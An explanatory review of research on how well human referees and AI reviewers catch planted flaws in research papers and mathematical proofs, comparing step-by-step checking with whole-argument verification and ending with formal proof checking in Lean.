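Sometimes the exchange never reaches a conclusion. One interviewee and a colleague spent several weeks on a paper they believed was wrong, but couldn't find a mistake. An editor couldn't get anyone to comment on another paper, and learned at a party that this was because specialists doubted the result but hadn't found an error yet. Such doubts can be well founded, as they were about Deolalikar's proof, but an editor has no easy way to tell them from prejudice.

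### Errors that get past referees

George Bergman's reviews, on which Lamport based his estimate, also give a rough idea of how much referees miss. Bergman wrote 84 of them for *Mathematical Reviews*, and 28 report errors. In 11 of those, about 13% of the total, a stated result was wrong. In the other 17, Bergman reported a mistake in the proof but no false result. Lamport published these figures partly to correct his own claim, which he had repeated to audiences for years, that about a third of papers contained incorrect theorems.

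Bergman reviewed papers in his own area of algebra, and error rates in other areas could be different. He may also have missed some errors. Lamport had to guess whether the author believed each incorrect statement or had mistyped it. He classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and is somewhat reassured that he counted 17 errors both times. But he admits that he couldn't decide on one case the second time, and chose the classification that made the totals match.

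Among those first 51 reviews, two papers had false theorems because they relied on wrong results from other papers. A referee could have confirmed every deduction in such a paper and still approved a false theorem. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees described a doctoral student who was presenting a result at the blackboard when the supervisor saw that it couldn't be true. The student had checked all his own calculations, but the error was in a published paper he had used.

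Mathematicians typically discover published mistakes when they try to build on a result or prove it by another method. Often the authors find the mistakes themselves. Errors may remain indefinitely in papers that nobody uses, which is a problem for an overseer who has to approve AI work before anyone relies on it.

AI critics therefore don't have to be very good to match human experts, either at checking individual lines or at judging the whole argument. Medical reviewers miss most planted flaws, including serious ones that are visible in a single passage. Specialists in mathematics can often tell that a result is too strong for its methods, but they may be unable to say where the argument fails, and they can approve long passages because the conclusions seem plausible. None of these studies tested the same reviewers on local errors and structural flaws of equal difficulty, so they don't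 show whether people are better at finding one than the other.

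## Do AI reviewers of research papers miss flaws in the overall argument?

Researchers test AI reviewers much as the BMJ tested its human reviewers, by putting known flaws into papers and counting how many the reviews mention. In some tests, AI reviewers hardly react when a paper is altered so that its conclusions no longer follow from its results. In others, they catch faulty reasoning more often than a wrong sign in an equation. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests used different models, flaws and instructions.

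### Breaking the link between results and claims

The most direct evidence that AI reviewers miss flaws in a paper's overall argument is an experiment in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025). Dycke and Gurevych wanted flaws that a reviewer could find without outside knowledge, so they first modeled what a paper's argument consists of, which they call its research logic.

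The research logic is a graph with four levels. The lowest is the method, or experimental setup. It produces results, groups of results support conclusions, and groups of conclusions support findings, which are the contributions the paper claims. A finding is sound if its conclusions are all sound and jointly support it, and a conclusion is sound if the same is true of its results. A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it. Judging the method takes knowledge of the field, but a reader can check the higher links mostly from the paper.

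Suppose a paper reports that a translation program beat its best rival by five points on French and seven on Spanish. It concludes that the program is better at each language, and therefore finds that it leads the field in French and Spanish. If someone changes "French and Spanish" to "European languages" in that finding, every number is still correct, but the conclusions no longer support the finding.

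Dycke and Gurevych had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extract this graph from papers that AI conferences had accepted, and then damage it at one of three levels:

- Findings: the model turned a correlation into a cause, reversed the direction of a causal claim, or deleted a condition.
- Conclusions: it added a result that the experiments never produced. One paper that reported a 5% gain in accuracy on a set of math problems now also mentions a 7% gain that nobody measured.
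- Results: it weakened or negated a result, so that the conclusion lost its support. In one table, a consistency score for ChatGPT fell from 0.907 to 0.807.

The model then rewrote the passages where the altered claim appeared, producing 391 flawed versions of 133 papers. Three researchers checked a sample and judged that 90% of the edits made the paper less sound, though they often disagreed about individual edits.

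To measure how much a review changes when nothing important in the paper does, Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 neutral versions. They switched sentences between active and passive voice, changed American spelling to British, added small language mistakes, or moved tables and captions to the end. If AI reviewers respond to bad logic, their reviews of the flawed versions should differ more from the review of the original than their reviews of the neutral versions do. The researchers looked for more comments about soundness, a smaller share of positive remarks, and a lower overall score.

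None of the twelve reviewing systems showed a significant difference on any of these measures. The systems included plain prompts to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, a program in which several AI agents discuss the paper, and models that other researchers had trained on real peer reviews.

A null result could mean that the measures don't change even when a reviewer spots a flaw, so Dycke and Gurevych added an "oracle", which imitates a reviewer that spots every flaw. It takes GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper, paraphrases it, adds a comment about the flaw and lowers the score. All three measures showed a significant difference for the oracle. When Dycke and Gurevych divided the effect of the flaws by the ordinary variation among reviews of neutral versions, the oracle scored 1.70 and the best real system scored 0.13.

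The oracle shows that the experiment would have recognized a perfect reviewer, but it tells us less about whether the experiment would have recognized one that catches a fifth of the flaws. Apart from the added comment, the oracle's reviews of two versions of a paper differ only in wording. The real systems often changed their criticisms after a neutral edit. Only 27% to 57% of all the points in a pair of such reviews appeared in both, depending on the system. That much variation could easily obscure an occasional comment about the planted flaw. The experiment therefore shows that these systems don't reliably notice broken logic, but it doesn't rule out that they sometimes do.

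*ProReviewer* describes a later test, on 115 of the altered papers, that checked whether each review identified the planted flaw itself. Three reviewing programs running on a newer model, Qwen3.5-397B, listed the flaw as a weakness 15% to 21% of the time. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained to investigate papers did so 27% of the time. The three programs caught altered findings least often, at 9% to 10%, compared with 16% to 26% for altered results and 20% to 27% for altered conclusions.

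The trained model keeps a log of claims and open questions as it reads. Some of the errors counted as misses were in this log, but the model left them out of its review.

### Reading with a running summary

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. They planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics, and ran the most expensive models on 24 of them. OpenAIReview, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed best. It is an open-source program from a research group in Chicago, not from OpenAI.

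OpenAIReview splits a paper into passages of roughly equal length and reviews them in order. With each passage, the model also receives the neighboring passages and a running summary of the notation, definitions, key equations, theorems, assumptions and claims in the paper so far. It looks for errors in the passage and for conflicts with this context. A separate model call then adds anything new to the summary. After the last passage, the program merges duplicate comments.

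For example, section 2 of a paper might define N as the number of patients, and section 6 might use it for the number of hospital visits. The model can catch the conflict while reading section 6, but only if the summary includes the definition from section 2. Spolsky's naming rule for variables similarly puts the relevant fact where the reader needs it.

Nguyen and colleagues compared this procedure with a single prompt asking GPT-5.5 to review the whole paper:

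| Type of planted error | Found with a single prompt | Found with the running summary |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67% | 85% |
| False claim | 67% | 83% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60% | 70% |
| Local edit to the mathematics | 46% | 47% |
| All types | 60% | 72% |

The experimental errors include reversed causes and misinterpreted results, and the reasoning errors include circular arguments and missing cases in a proof. The local edits flip a sign, change a subscript or alter a number. The running summary helped with every type except local edits, as one would expect if it mainly helps by connecting distant passages. But GPT-5.5 did worst on local edits even with a single prompt, so the summary isn't the only reason these results go against the simple claim.

 

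We can't safely conclude from this table that AI reviewers judge arguments better than details. Some of the prose errors were probably visible within one paragraph, which makes them local too. When the researchers checked 40 planted errors by hand, they found two that weren't errors and five doubtful cases, mostly among the numerical edits and the empirical claims. The 24 papers may also have contained only ten or so reasoning errors. All four systems in the main comparison scored a multiple of 10% on them, which would be a coincidence if there were many more.

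The models also ran with their reasoning mode off, which may impair their algebra more than their reading of prose. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 76% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics papers and 91% of those in machine-learning papers. Its 47% in the other test is therefore a poor guide to how well it checks mathematics in general. In astrophysics, it also found 73% of "general issues", a category that ranges from typos to contradictions between the abstract and the body.

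### Asking about the whole argument

AI reviewers may also miss structural flaws because nobody has asked them to look for them. The best evidence for this comes from a trial at AAAI, a major AI conference, which Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labeled AI review and at least two human reviews.

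The system ran on GPT-5 and examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The story stage covered the problem, the gap in earlier work, the core contribution and whether the evidence supported the paper's main story. The system then drafted a review, criticized it and revised it.

Biswas and colleagues tested the system on 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference. Given only a single general prompt, GPT-5 found 61% of the correctness errors and 35% of the story errors, as the simple claim predicts. The full system found 76% and 67%, which narrowed the gap from 26 percentage points to 9.

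The story stage alone also found 67% of the story errors. It runs first, so it had no findings from other stages to build on. GPT-5 could apparently detect most of these flaws but seldom did when the prompt just asked for a review. The result may overstate how well the system works, because the same team defined the error types and wrote the stages to match them. Two people who inspected 35 of the planted errors agreed that 22 were worth mentioning in a review, including five of the six story errors but only three of the seven significance errors.

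In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from instructions. They studied 72 projects from a graduate statistics course, in which students fitted models to data such as counts of infections. About five other students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and combined their comments. Four agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed the same projects. One had no special instructions, and the other three had a checklist for this type of analysis, in some cases with course notes or a procedure for challenging their own criticisms. On average, each agent raised 32% to 36% of the issues people had raised, and the differences among the agents were not significant.

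The instructions did change what the agents wrote about. In one semester's 16 projects, an agent with the checklist objected about 13 times that the students hadn't compared their model with a simpler one. The agent without the checklist never raised this objection. But the checklist covered statistical methods, such as how to construct a confidence interval, not whether the conclusions follow. These results are compatible with the AAAI test if a model tends to find the types of flaw named in its instructions.

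A checklist can also distract an AI reviewer. In one project, students compared a disease model with and without immigration. Their code defined the immigration version but never rebuilt the model to include it, so both sets of calculations almost certainly ran without immigration. Only the agent without special instructions noticed. Lee and colleagues confirmed the problem by inspecting two passages of code about 140 lines apart. The human reviewers had missed this structural flaw, which ruined the comparison.

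Some models depend on instructions more than others. Zubeldia and colleagues tested models with a one-sentence request for a referee report and with a 978-line prompt. On astrophysics papers, the longer prompt raised the share of planted errors found from 12% to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37% to 53% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 barely changed, from 60% to 61%.

### What people raise and AI reviewers don't

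Tests with planted errors can't show which problems reviewers choose to raise in ordinary papers. Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI comments on 70 conference papers and grouped them by content. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole.

The main themes in that group were novelty, scope and motivation. One human reviewer, for example, complained that a paper merely combined two existing models. An unoriginal paper can still have a sound argument, though its lack of originality may be a good reason to reject it. The comparison may also undercount the AI's broader criticisms, because Nguyen and colleagues evaluated only OpenAIReview's comments on particular passages and not its overall assessment of each paper.

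The AAAI survey has the same ambiguity. In its 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, and by the most for identifying technical errors. About 47% of the reviewers and chairs agreed that the AI had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch. But 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught, and only 14% disagreed. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged the big picture poorly, by which respondents meant novelty, significance and impact. People chose whether to respond, so they may not be typical.

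Lee and colleagues come closer to addressing whether AI reviewers miss flaws in a paper's overall argument. They collected 271 issues that people had raised and all four agents had missed. Of these, 79 concerned argumentation and narrative, 77 the interpretation of statistics, 60 presentation, 40 ways to improve the model, and 15 knowledge of the subject or data.

AI agents extracted the issues from the human reviews and matched them to the AI reviews, and Claude sorted the misses into themes. The researchers checked a sample of the matches and judged 75% clearly correct, 7% incorrect and the rest open to dispute. Some of the misses were minor. The researchers' two examples of argumentation problems are a request for more background on the epidemic in California and Texas, and a complaint that a report didn't explain what it meant by a "peak rodent year".

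More importantly, the themes cover only the issues that the agents missed. If 29% of the issues they caught also concerned argumentation, they were no worse at catching problems with argumentation than at catching other problems.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' referees, and the rest came from AI agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents could read the supplementary files and computer code as well as the paper. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and judged the evidence for those that scored above 0.

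Each paper's best human referee was correct in 92% of their criticisms, compared with 82% to 86% for the AI reviewers and 79% for the worst human referee. But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more significant, with average significance scores of 1.53 to 1.61, compared with 1.39 for the best referee. GPT-5.2 earned full marks on all three measures for 60% of its criticisms, compared with 48% for the best referee.

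These figures are evidence against the idea that AI reviewers find only trivial faults. However, each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, while the human reviews contained about nine on average. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a handicap for the AI, but it may also have helped by giving the AI a reason to leave out small points. A human referee who adds a list of typos lowers the average importance of their criticisms.

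An AI reviewer leaves out most of the criticisms that a given human referee makes, and so does a second human referee. A single AI reviewer made about 27% of the first referee's criticisms, and the second referee made 26%. Three AI reviewers together made 46% of the human criticisms and commented on the same part of the paper for 83%.

The AI reviewers made the same criticisms as each other much more often than the human reviewers did. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another, and found that both criticisms made the same point in about 21% of AI pairs and 3% of human pairs. These figures exaggerate the difference because the AI reviews were shorter. If two reviews share two points, 2 of 16 pairs match when each review has four criticisms, but only 2 of 81 match when each has nine.

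### Field knowledge, long papers and omissions

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study also wrote 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviews. The most common weakness, described in 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For instance, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because the collaboration at CERN keeps them internally and nobody expects the authors to release them. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

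In these cases, the AI reviewer found a real feature of the paper but misjudged how much it mattered. This is a serious weakness when judging a whole argument, because the verdict depends on which gaps are damaging. This error is different from failing to see how the parts of the argument fit together.

In 37 comments, the experts objected that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper corrects that bias with an equation and several lines of text. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the way agents handle long documents. When an agent has read more files than it can hold at once, it replaces some of them with a summary that leaves out details. OpenAIReview's running summary presumably carries the same risk.

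Yet 15 comments praised AI reviewers for catching inconsistencies between sections, such as a mismatch between the abstract and the results. The experts commented only when something stood out to them, so these numbers don't measure how often the AI reviewers succeeded or failed at such comparisons.

Zubeldia and colleagues offer more direct evidence that outside knowledge matters. Some of the errors they planted misreported a cited paper's findings. In astrophysics, the researchers' own program, which retrieves and reads the cited papers, found 47% of these errors, and no other reviewer found more than 27%. In machine learning, three systems found 58% to 60% without being required to retrieve the papers. The researchers think the models know the machine-learning literature better.

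Finding omissions may require the same sort of knowledge. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy, so he made it harder, partly by deleting important information. GPT-5.5 did best, finding 71 errors. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

In one paper, Litvak removed the details of preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, readers couldn't rule out that the authors had tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. No system flagged this possibility, and nothing in the remaining text would have prompted one to.

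Litvak doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so we don't know what share of the omissions the systems found. He also checked only some of the errors by hand. But his result and the complaints in Kim and colleagues' study suggest that an overseer should be cautious about what AI reviewers say is missing, because they overlook real omissions and report ones that don't exist.

### How the length of the review and the choice of model affect the results

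A reviewer that makes more comments has more chances to mention a planted flaw. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 errors, while the commercial service Reviewer3 made 125 and found 30. The relationship isn't exact, since GPT-5.5 made more comments (704) but found fewer errors (66) with its reasoning mode off. Reviewer3 also did poorly in Nguyen and colleagues' test, scoring 27%, but they point out that it is meant to give authors a few high-priority comments.

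Kim and colleagues varied the number of comments GPT-5.4 could make. On a benchmark made from their expert ratings, the model matched 27% of the human referees' best criticisms when limited to five comments and 42% when limited to fifteen. An AI judge considered about 95% of the model's comments correct, significant and well supported under both limits. Some apparent blind spots are therefore criticisms that the model can make but leaves out of a short review.

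Longer reviews make more work for the overseer. OpenAIReview averaged 19 comments per paper with GPT-5.5, and an overseer may have to pick out the one that undermines the argument. When members of the public used a version running on Claude Opus 4.6, they voted down 283 comments. An AI judge classified 109 of these as false alarms and another 49 as trivial.

The choice of model makes an even larger difference. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors in astrophysics papers, five times as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro found with the same one-sentence prompt. Two small models that other researchers had trained to review papers found less than 3%, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on. A general claim about AI reviewers can therefore be badly wrong for some current models.

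Dycke and Gurevych's models were old, but the newer Qwen model still missed about four in five of the flaws they planted. Either that model was weak or the flaws were unusually hard to find. Running GPT-5.5 on the same altered papers would help to separate these explanations, but none of these studies did so. If it found 70% of the flaws, the original result would mostly reflect the models of the time. If it found only 20%, its high scores on other planted errors would be a poor guide to whether it can tell when a paper's findings go beyond its evidence.

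## Is a proof better checked step by step or as a whole?

Mathematical proofs are a clearer test of AI reviewers than research papers, because experts can usually settle whether a proof is valid. Step-level verification checks a proof or chain of reasoning one deduction at a time, while whole-argument verification checks the complete proof as a whole, including whether it establishes its stated conclusion. Each method can catch flaws that the other misses, and some recent systems use both.

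### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used early test of step-level verification. It contains 3,400 AI-written solutions to math problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. The model being tested has to identify the earliest step that contains an error, or conclude that every step is correct.

One of the problems asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360 to get cos 208°. It then replaces cos 208° with cos(−28°), claiming that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), but the two have opposite signs. The next step turns this into cos 28°, and the last gives the answer as 28 instead of 152. The last two steps apply valid rules to a wrong starting point, so people could disagree about whether they are errors. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues asked only for the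 first error.

Experts can disagree even about which step contains the first error. Zheng and colleagues had experts with doctoral-level training label solutions, and kept a solution only if three of at most five experts gave the same label. They discarded about 30%. Among the flawed solutions they kept from the hardest set of problems, the first three experts all agreed on only 48%. In the same set, 52% of the solutions that reached the correct final answer contained a wrong step, so a correct answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

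The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that calls every solution correct gets zero. In the original tests, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 87.9. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) still listed o1-mini's score as the highest, well above the 75.8 of its own best model. But it included no frontier models from 2026, so we can learn little from these scores about what the strongest current models can do.

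Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a weakness of checkers that are given only the current step and the ones before it. Suppose a solution reads, "Let x = 4. Then the total is 15, which is too small, so x must be larger." A checker that stops after the first sentence may mark x = 4 as an error, although the solver was only trying it out. When they gave their model the later steps as well, the share of cases in which it marked the wrong step as the error fell from 37.6% to 15.7%.

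Later steps can also expose an error that looked harmless at first. Suppose an author concludes in step 2 of a medical argument that a patient has bacterial pneumonia, reasons sensibly from that diagnosis for three steps, and recommends antibiotics in step 6, even though the patient's tests point to a virus. A reader might notice the conflict only in step 6, but the author has to fix step 2.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, built a program called PRO to trace such errors to their source. PRO checks whether each step follows from the problem and the steps accepted so far, and whether the next step can build on it. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO breaks that part of the argument into smaller pieces and checks again. When PRO finds a conflict, it lists up to five steps that could have caused it, rewrites each one,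 and checks whether the rewrite removes the conflict. A model then picks the most likely source.

The benefit seems to grow with the length of the argument. On an arithmetic task of adjustable length, PRO and a checker that only works forward scored about the same on the shortest problems (98% and 99%). On the longest problems, PRO scored 57% and the forward-only checker scored 47%.

On 450 medical arguments, PRO, using the model Qwen2.5-32B, found the source of the error in 40% of the flawed arguments, compared with 28% for the forward-only checker and 18% for a single reading of the whole argument. But PRO accepted only 71% of the correct arguments, compared with 82% for the forward-only checker and 99% for the single reading. An overseer who used PRO would catch more errors but also spend more time on false alarms.

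### Fatal and recoverable errors

The first error in a proof may not matter. AI-written proofs often contain a small slip, such as a wrong index, well before the flaw that invalidates them. ProcessBench scores checkers on finding the earliest error, so a checker could get full marks for finding the slip without noticing the later flaw.

For this reason, *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors, which invalidate the overall reasoning, from recoverable ones, which a minor correction or added justification would fix. Its test of verifiers contains 888 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. A verifier has to judge whether each proof is valid and explain why, and another model compares the explanation with the experts' analysis.

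GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs but correctly explained what was wrong with only 55%. It also rejected 21% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more lenient, accepting 96% of the valid proofs and rejecting only 38% of the invalid ones. The best overall score, which combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs and gives credit only for sound explanations, was 65.1 out of 100. The researchers had deliberately kept proofs on which an AI verifier gave inconsistent verdicts, so these scores are probably lower than the same models would get on ordinary proofs.

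Kong and colleagues conclude that verifiers struggle with global flaws, which a reader can find only by examining the whole argument. Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 25 were incomplete or referred incorrectly to earlier steps, and 74 had reasoning errors. But the reasoning errors include circular arguments as well as false claims and miscalculations, many of which would be visible in a single line. The counts also don't show that global flaws were harder to find, because they leave out the flaws that GPT-5.5 caught.

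When GPT-5.5 wrote proofs itself, incompleteness or a bad reference accounted for only 2 of its 94 failures. As a verifier, it overlooked this type of flaw in 25 proofs by other models, even though it could usually avoid the flaw in its own.

GPT-5.5 was also sometimes too strict. In 94 of the 95 cases where it rejected a valid proof, it had treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or an unusual choice of notation, as a serious error. Scientists complained of similar mistakes in AI reviews of their papers, where the reviewer misjudged how much a gap mattered.

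### Making a model justify every step

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, offers a reason to check steps separately. A model that reads a whole proof at once may accept a false statement because everything around it looks rigorous. Sun's program therefore makes the model expand each deduction into a more detailed one that reaches the same conclusion by the same route. The model has to sort whatever it uses into three groups:

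- Context from the proof: assumptions, definitions and earlier results that still apply at this point.
- Outside theorems: results from the literature, each with a proof or a precise source and a note on why it applies.
- Trivial background: basic logic and arithmetic that nobody would cite.

For example, the usual proof that √2 is irrational contains the step "a² is even, so a is even". The context is that a² is even and that a is a whole number, though the second fact may not be stated at this point. The outside theorem is that any whole number with an even square is even. The conclusion follows immediately from the context and the theorem.

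Every step starts as "open". The model may mark it "verified" only when the expansion is complete and every outside theorem has support. To mark it "flawed", the model must identify a specific false statement or invalid inference and then check that finding again. Failing to expand a step is a reason for suspicion but doesn't count as finding a flaw. The model can split the step into smaller ones or search for a source. If five rounds in a row bring no progress, the program rejects the proof.

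Sun tested this on 21 AI-written proofs of research-level problems from a challenge called FirstProof. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. To get credit for rejecting a proof, a method also had to identify a step that was really at fault. The table gives averages over three runs:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt for the whole proof (GPT-5.4) | 8.3 | 7.7 |
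| Whole proof, with instructions to be strict and read every sentence (Codex 5.4) | 7.3 | 8 |
| One sentence at a time, with no rules about sources (Codex 5.4) | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's method (Codex 5.4) | 8 | 10 |

Whole-proof prompting caught about eight of the ten invalid proofs, and Sun's method caught all ten. But ten proofs is a small sample. A method that catches 74% of invalid proofs would have about a 5% chance of catching all ten, and running it three times on the same proofs doesn't make the sample larger. The plain sentence-by-sentence method also got 18 of the 21 right, so most of the improvement may come from reading in small pieces rather than from the rules about context and sources.

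Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when a single prompt asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from online discussions of these problems. That may be right, but given this result, we can't rule out whole-proof prompting. As with AI reviews of papers, the wording of the request may make a large difference.

One invalid proof fooled all three methods other than Sun's. It relied on a false rule about how a topological quantity behaves, which it presented as a standard fact. This was a local error because the rule is false wherever it appears, but a reader needed specialist knowledge to see it. Sun's method is well suited to such errors because it requires support for every outside theorem. Its success here is not evidence that it would notice an omitted case or a term whose meaning had shifted.

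The three valid proofs that Sun's method failed to verify all depended on unstated conventions. In one problem, specialists assume that the groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. In another, they assume that a certain matrix has no zeros on its diagonal. When Sun supplied the missing assumption and a reference solution for the first problem, the program verified the proof. A specialist would find it pedantic to object to such omissions, but an overseer from outside the field might be glad to see the assumption written down.

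A follow-up test showed that judging a step can require knowing the purpose of the argument. Sun ran the program ten times on a shortened version of the proof with the false rule, and it rejected the proof nine times. But the reason it gave was that the step contradicted the rest of the proof. This was a proof by contradiction, in which the author assumes the opposite of the theorem and tries to derive a contradiction, so finding one doesn't show that the step is wrong.

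Sun's results and those of Zhang and colleagues seem to conflict about whether surrounding text helps a checker, but it can both help and mislead. Later steps may show what a step is for, while confident writing nearby may make a false claim look established. Sun's model can still consult the rest of the proof, but it has to list the statements it relies on.

### Reading the assembled proof

Suppose a team divides a proof about whole numbers into two sections, one for odd numbers and one for multiples of 4. Each section may be correct, but together they leave out numbers such as 2, 6 and 10. No reviewer who checks a section against its assignment will find this mistake, because it lies in how the team divided the work.

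This danger is greatest when a system writes a proof in separate pieces. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar Colosseum*, describe a Google system that does so, and that has produced one draft 75 pages long. It makes a plan, divides the plan into sections, and records which sections depend on which. Separate model calls then write the sections, some of them in parallel. A reviewer checks each section against its assignment and against the earlier sections it uses. After every section has passed, the system assembles the proof, and a final verifier reads it alongside the original problem. It looks for several kinds of failure:

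- A section uses an earlier result in a situation where its assumptions don't hold.
- Notation or definitions change from one section to another.
- The proof leaves out a case.
- The conclusion differs from the theorem that the system was supposed to prove.
- A section's reviewer accepted a claim only conditionally, but later sections treat it as established.

The verifier has to read to the end even if it finds a fatal gap early. When an error lies between two sections, the verifier must name both. The model that revises the proof therefore gets specific places to look for a structural flaw. If the flaw undermines the whole strategy, the system goes back to searching for a new strategy.

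Several verifiers read the proof independently, and the system combines their reports without taking a majority vote. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof. Suppose fifteen verifiers approve and the sixteenth points out that the proof doesn't cover n = 6. Anyone can confirm this by looking at the proof, and the fifteen approvals don't refute it because they show only that fifteen verifiers found no defect.

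Kong and colleagues tested a stricter version of this rule, using a verifier they had trained on expert annotations. They had the verifier read each proof eight times and accepted the proof only if it passed every time. On 94 proofs held back from training, the rule raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81% to 79%.

If errors in the eight readings had been independent, with the same rates on every proof, the rule would have rejected nearly all the invalid proofs and accepted only about 19% of the valid ones. Evidently, many of the same errors occurred in several readings, which kept the rule from rejecting most of the valid proofs but also limited how much the extra readings could help.

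Letting one reader veto a proof is risky if readers can't tell fatal errors from recoverable ones. A verifier as strict as GPT-5.5 could reject a valid proof over a single complaint about notation. Lin and colleagues reduce the risk by allowing a veto only for a concrete defect that is material to the argument.

They don't report a test of their system with and without the final verifier, so nobody knows how often the verifier catches something that the section reviews missed. The nearest evidence comes from 300 theorem-proving tasks based on papers from theoretical computer science conferences. An automated grader with access to the published proofs decided which answers were correct. The system solved 54% of the tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

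For each task, Lin and colleagues then had to choose which of the two proofs to submit. Choosing at random would have solved between 54% and 55% of the tasks, and always choosing correctly would have solved 77.3%. Using the Gemini 3.1 Pro system's internal verifier to choose solved 64.7%. They reached 71% by having Gemini 3.7 Flash write eight critiques of the other model's proof. They submitted that proof if Flash judged it correct in at least five of them.

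A majority vote makes more sense here than for deciding whether to trust a proof, because the choice was between uncertain proofs. The figures show that an AI judgment of a complete proof contains useful information, especially when a different model provides it. They don't show whether that information came from noticing structural flaws or bad steps.

### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker such as Lean largely removes the need to choose between the two methods. Checking each line is enough because Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from what came before. But somebody has to write out everything. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that proofs for human readers skip obvious steps and build on centuries of published work, whereas Lean needs every step and starts from the small part of mathematics that people have already formalized.

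Until recently, this made formal checking impractical for most proofs. In *StepProof* (2025), Hu, Grechuk and colleagues tried to automate the translation, using a small language model and solutions to grade-school problems. On the first attempt, 5.3% of solutions passed the checker when the model translated them whole, and 6.1% passed when it translated them one sentence at a time. The sentence-by-sentence method still ended with a check that the sentences together proved the goal.

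In June 2026, Sun argued for checking proofs in ordinary language partly because advanced mathematics is hard to formalize. That reason weakened in October, when the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days.

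The project exposed errors in the published proof, most of them minor. The most notable one concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used a different route. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true although its proof was wrong. Mathematicians had relied on the classification for decades, and their confidence in the result turned out to be justified even though some of the details were wrong.

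Lean verifies every step of the proof, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. A careless author might formalize it as "for every n, there is a p greater than n such that, if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime." This is trivially true, because the if-then condition holds for any p that isn't prime. Lean would correctly approve a very short proof of this statement, and the author might mistakenly announce a proof of the conjecture.

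A mismatch between the formal theorem and the claim people make about it is a structural flaw. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, carries a warning that people still need to check its formal statements against the originals. Checking the statements is much less work than reading the proofs. For the classification of finite simple groups, a reader has to understand the final statement and the definitions behind it, such as those of the 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern, but can leave the millions of other lines to Lean.

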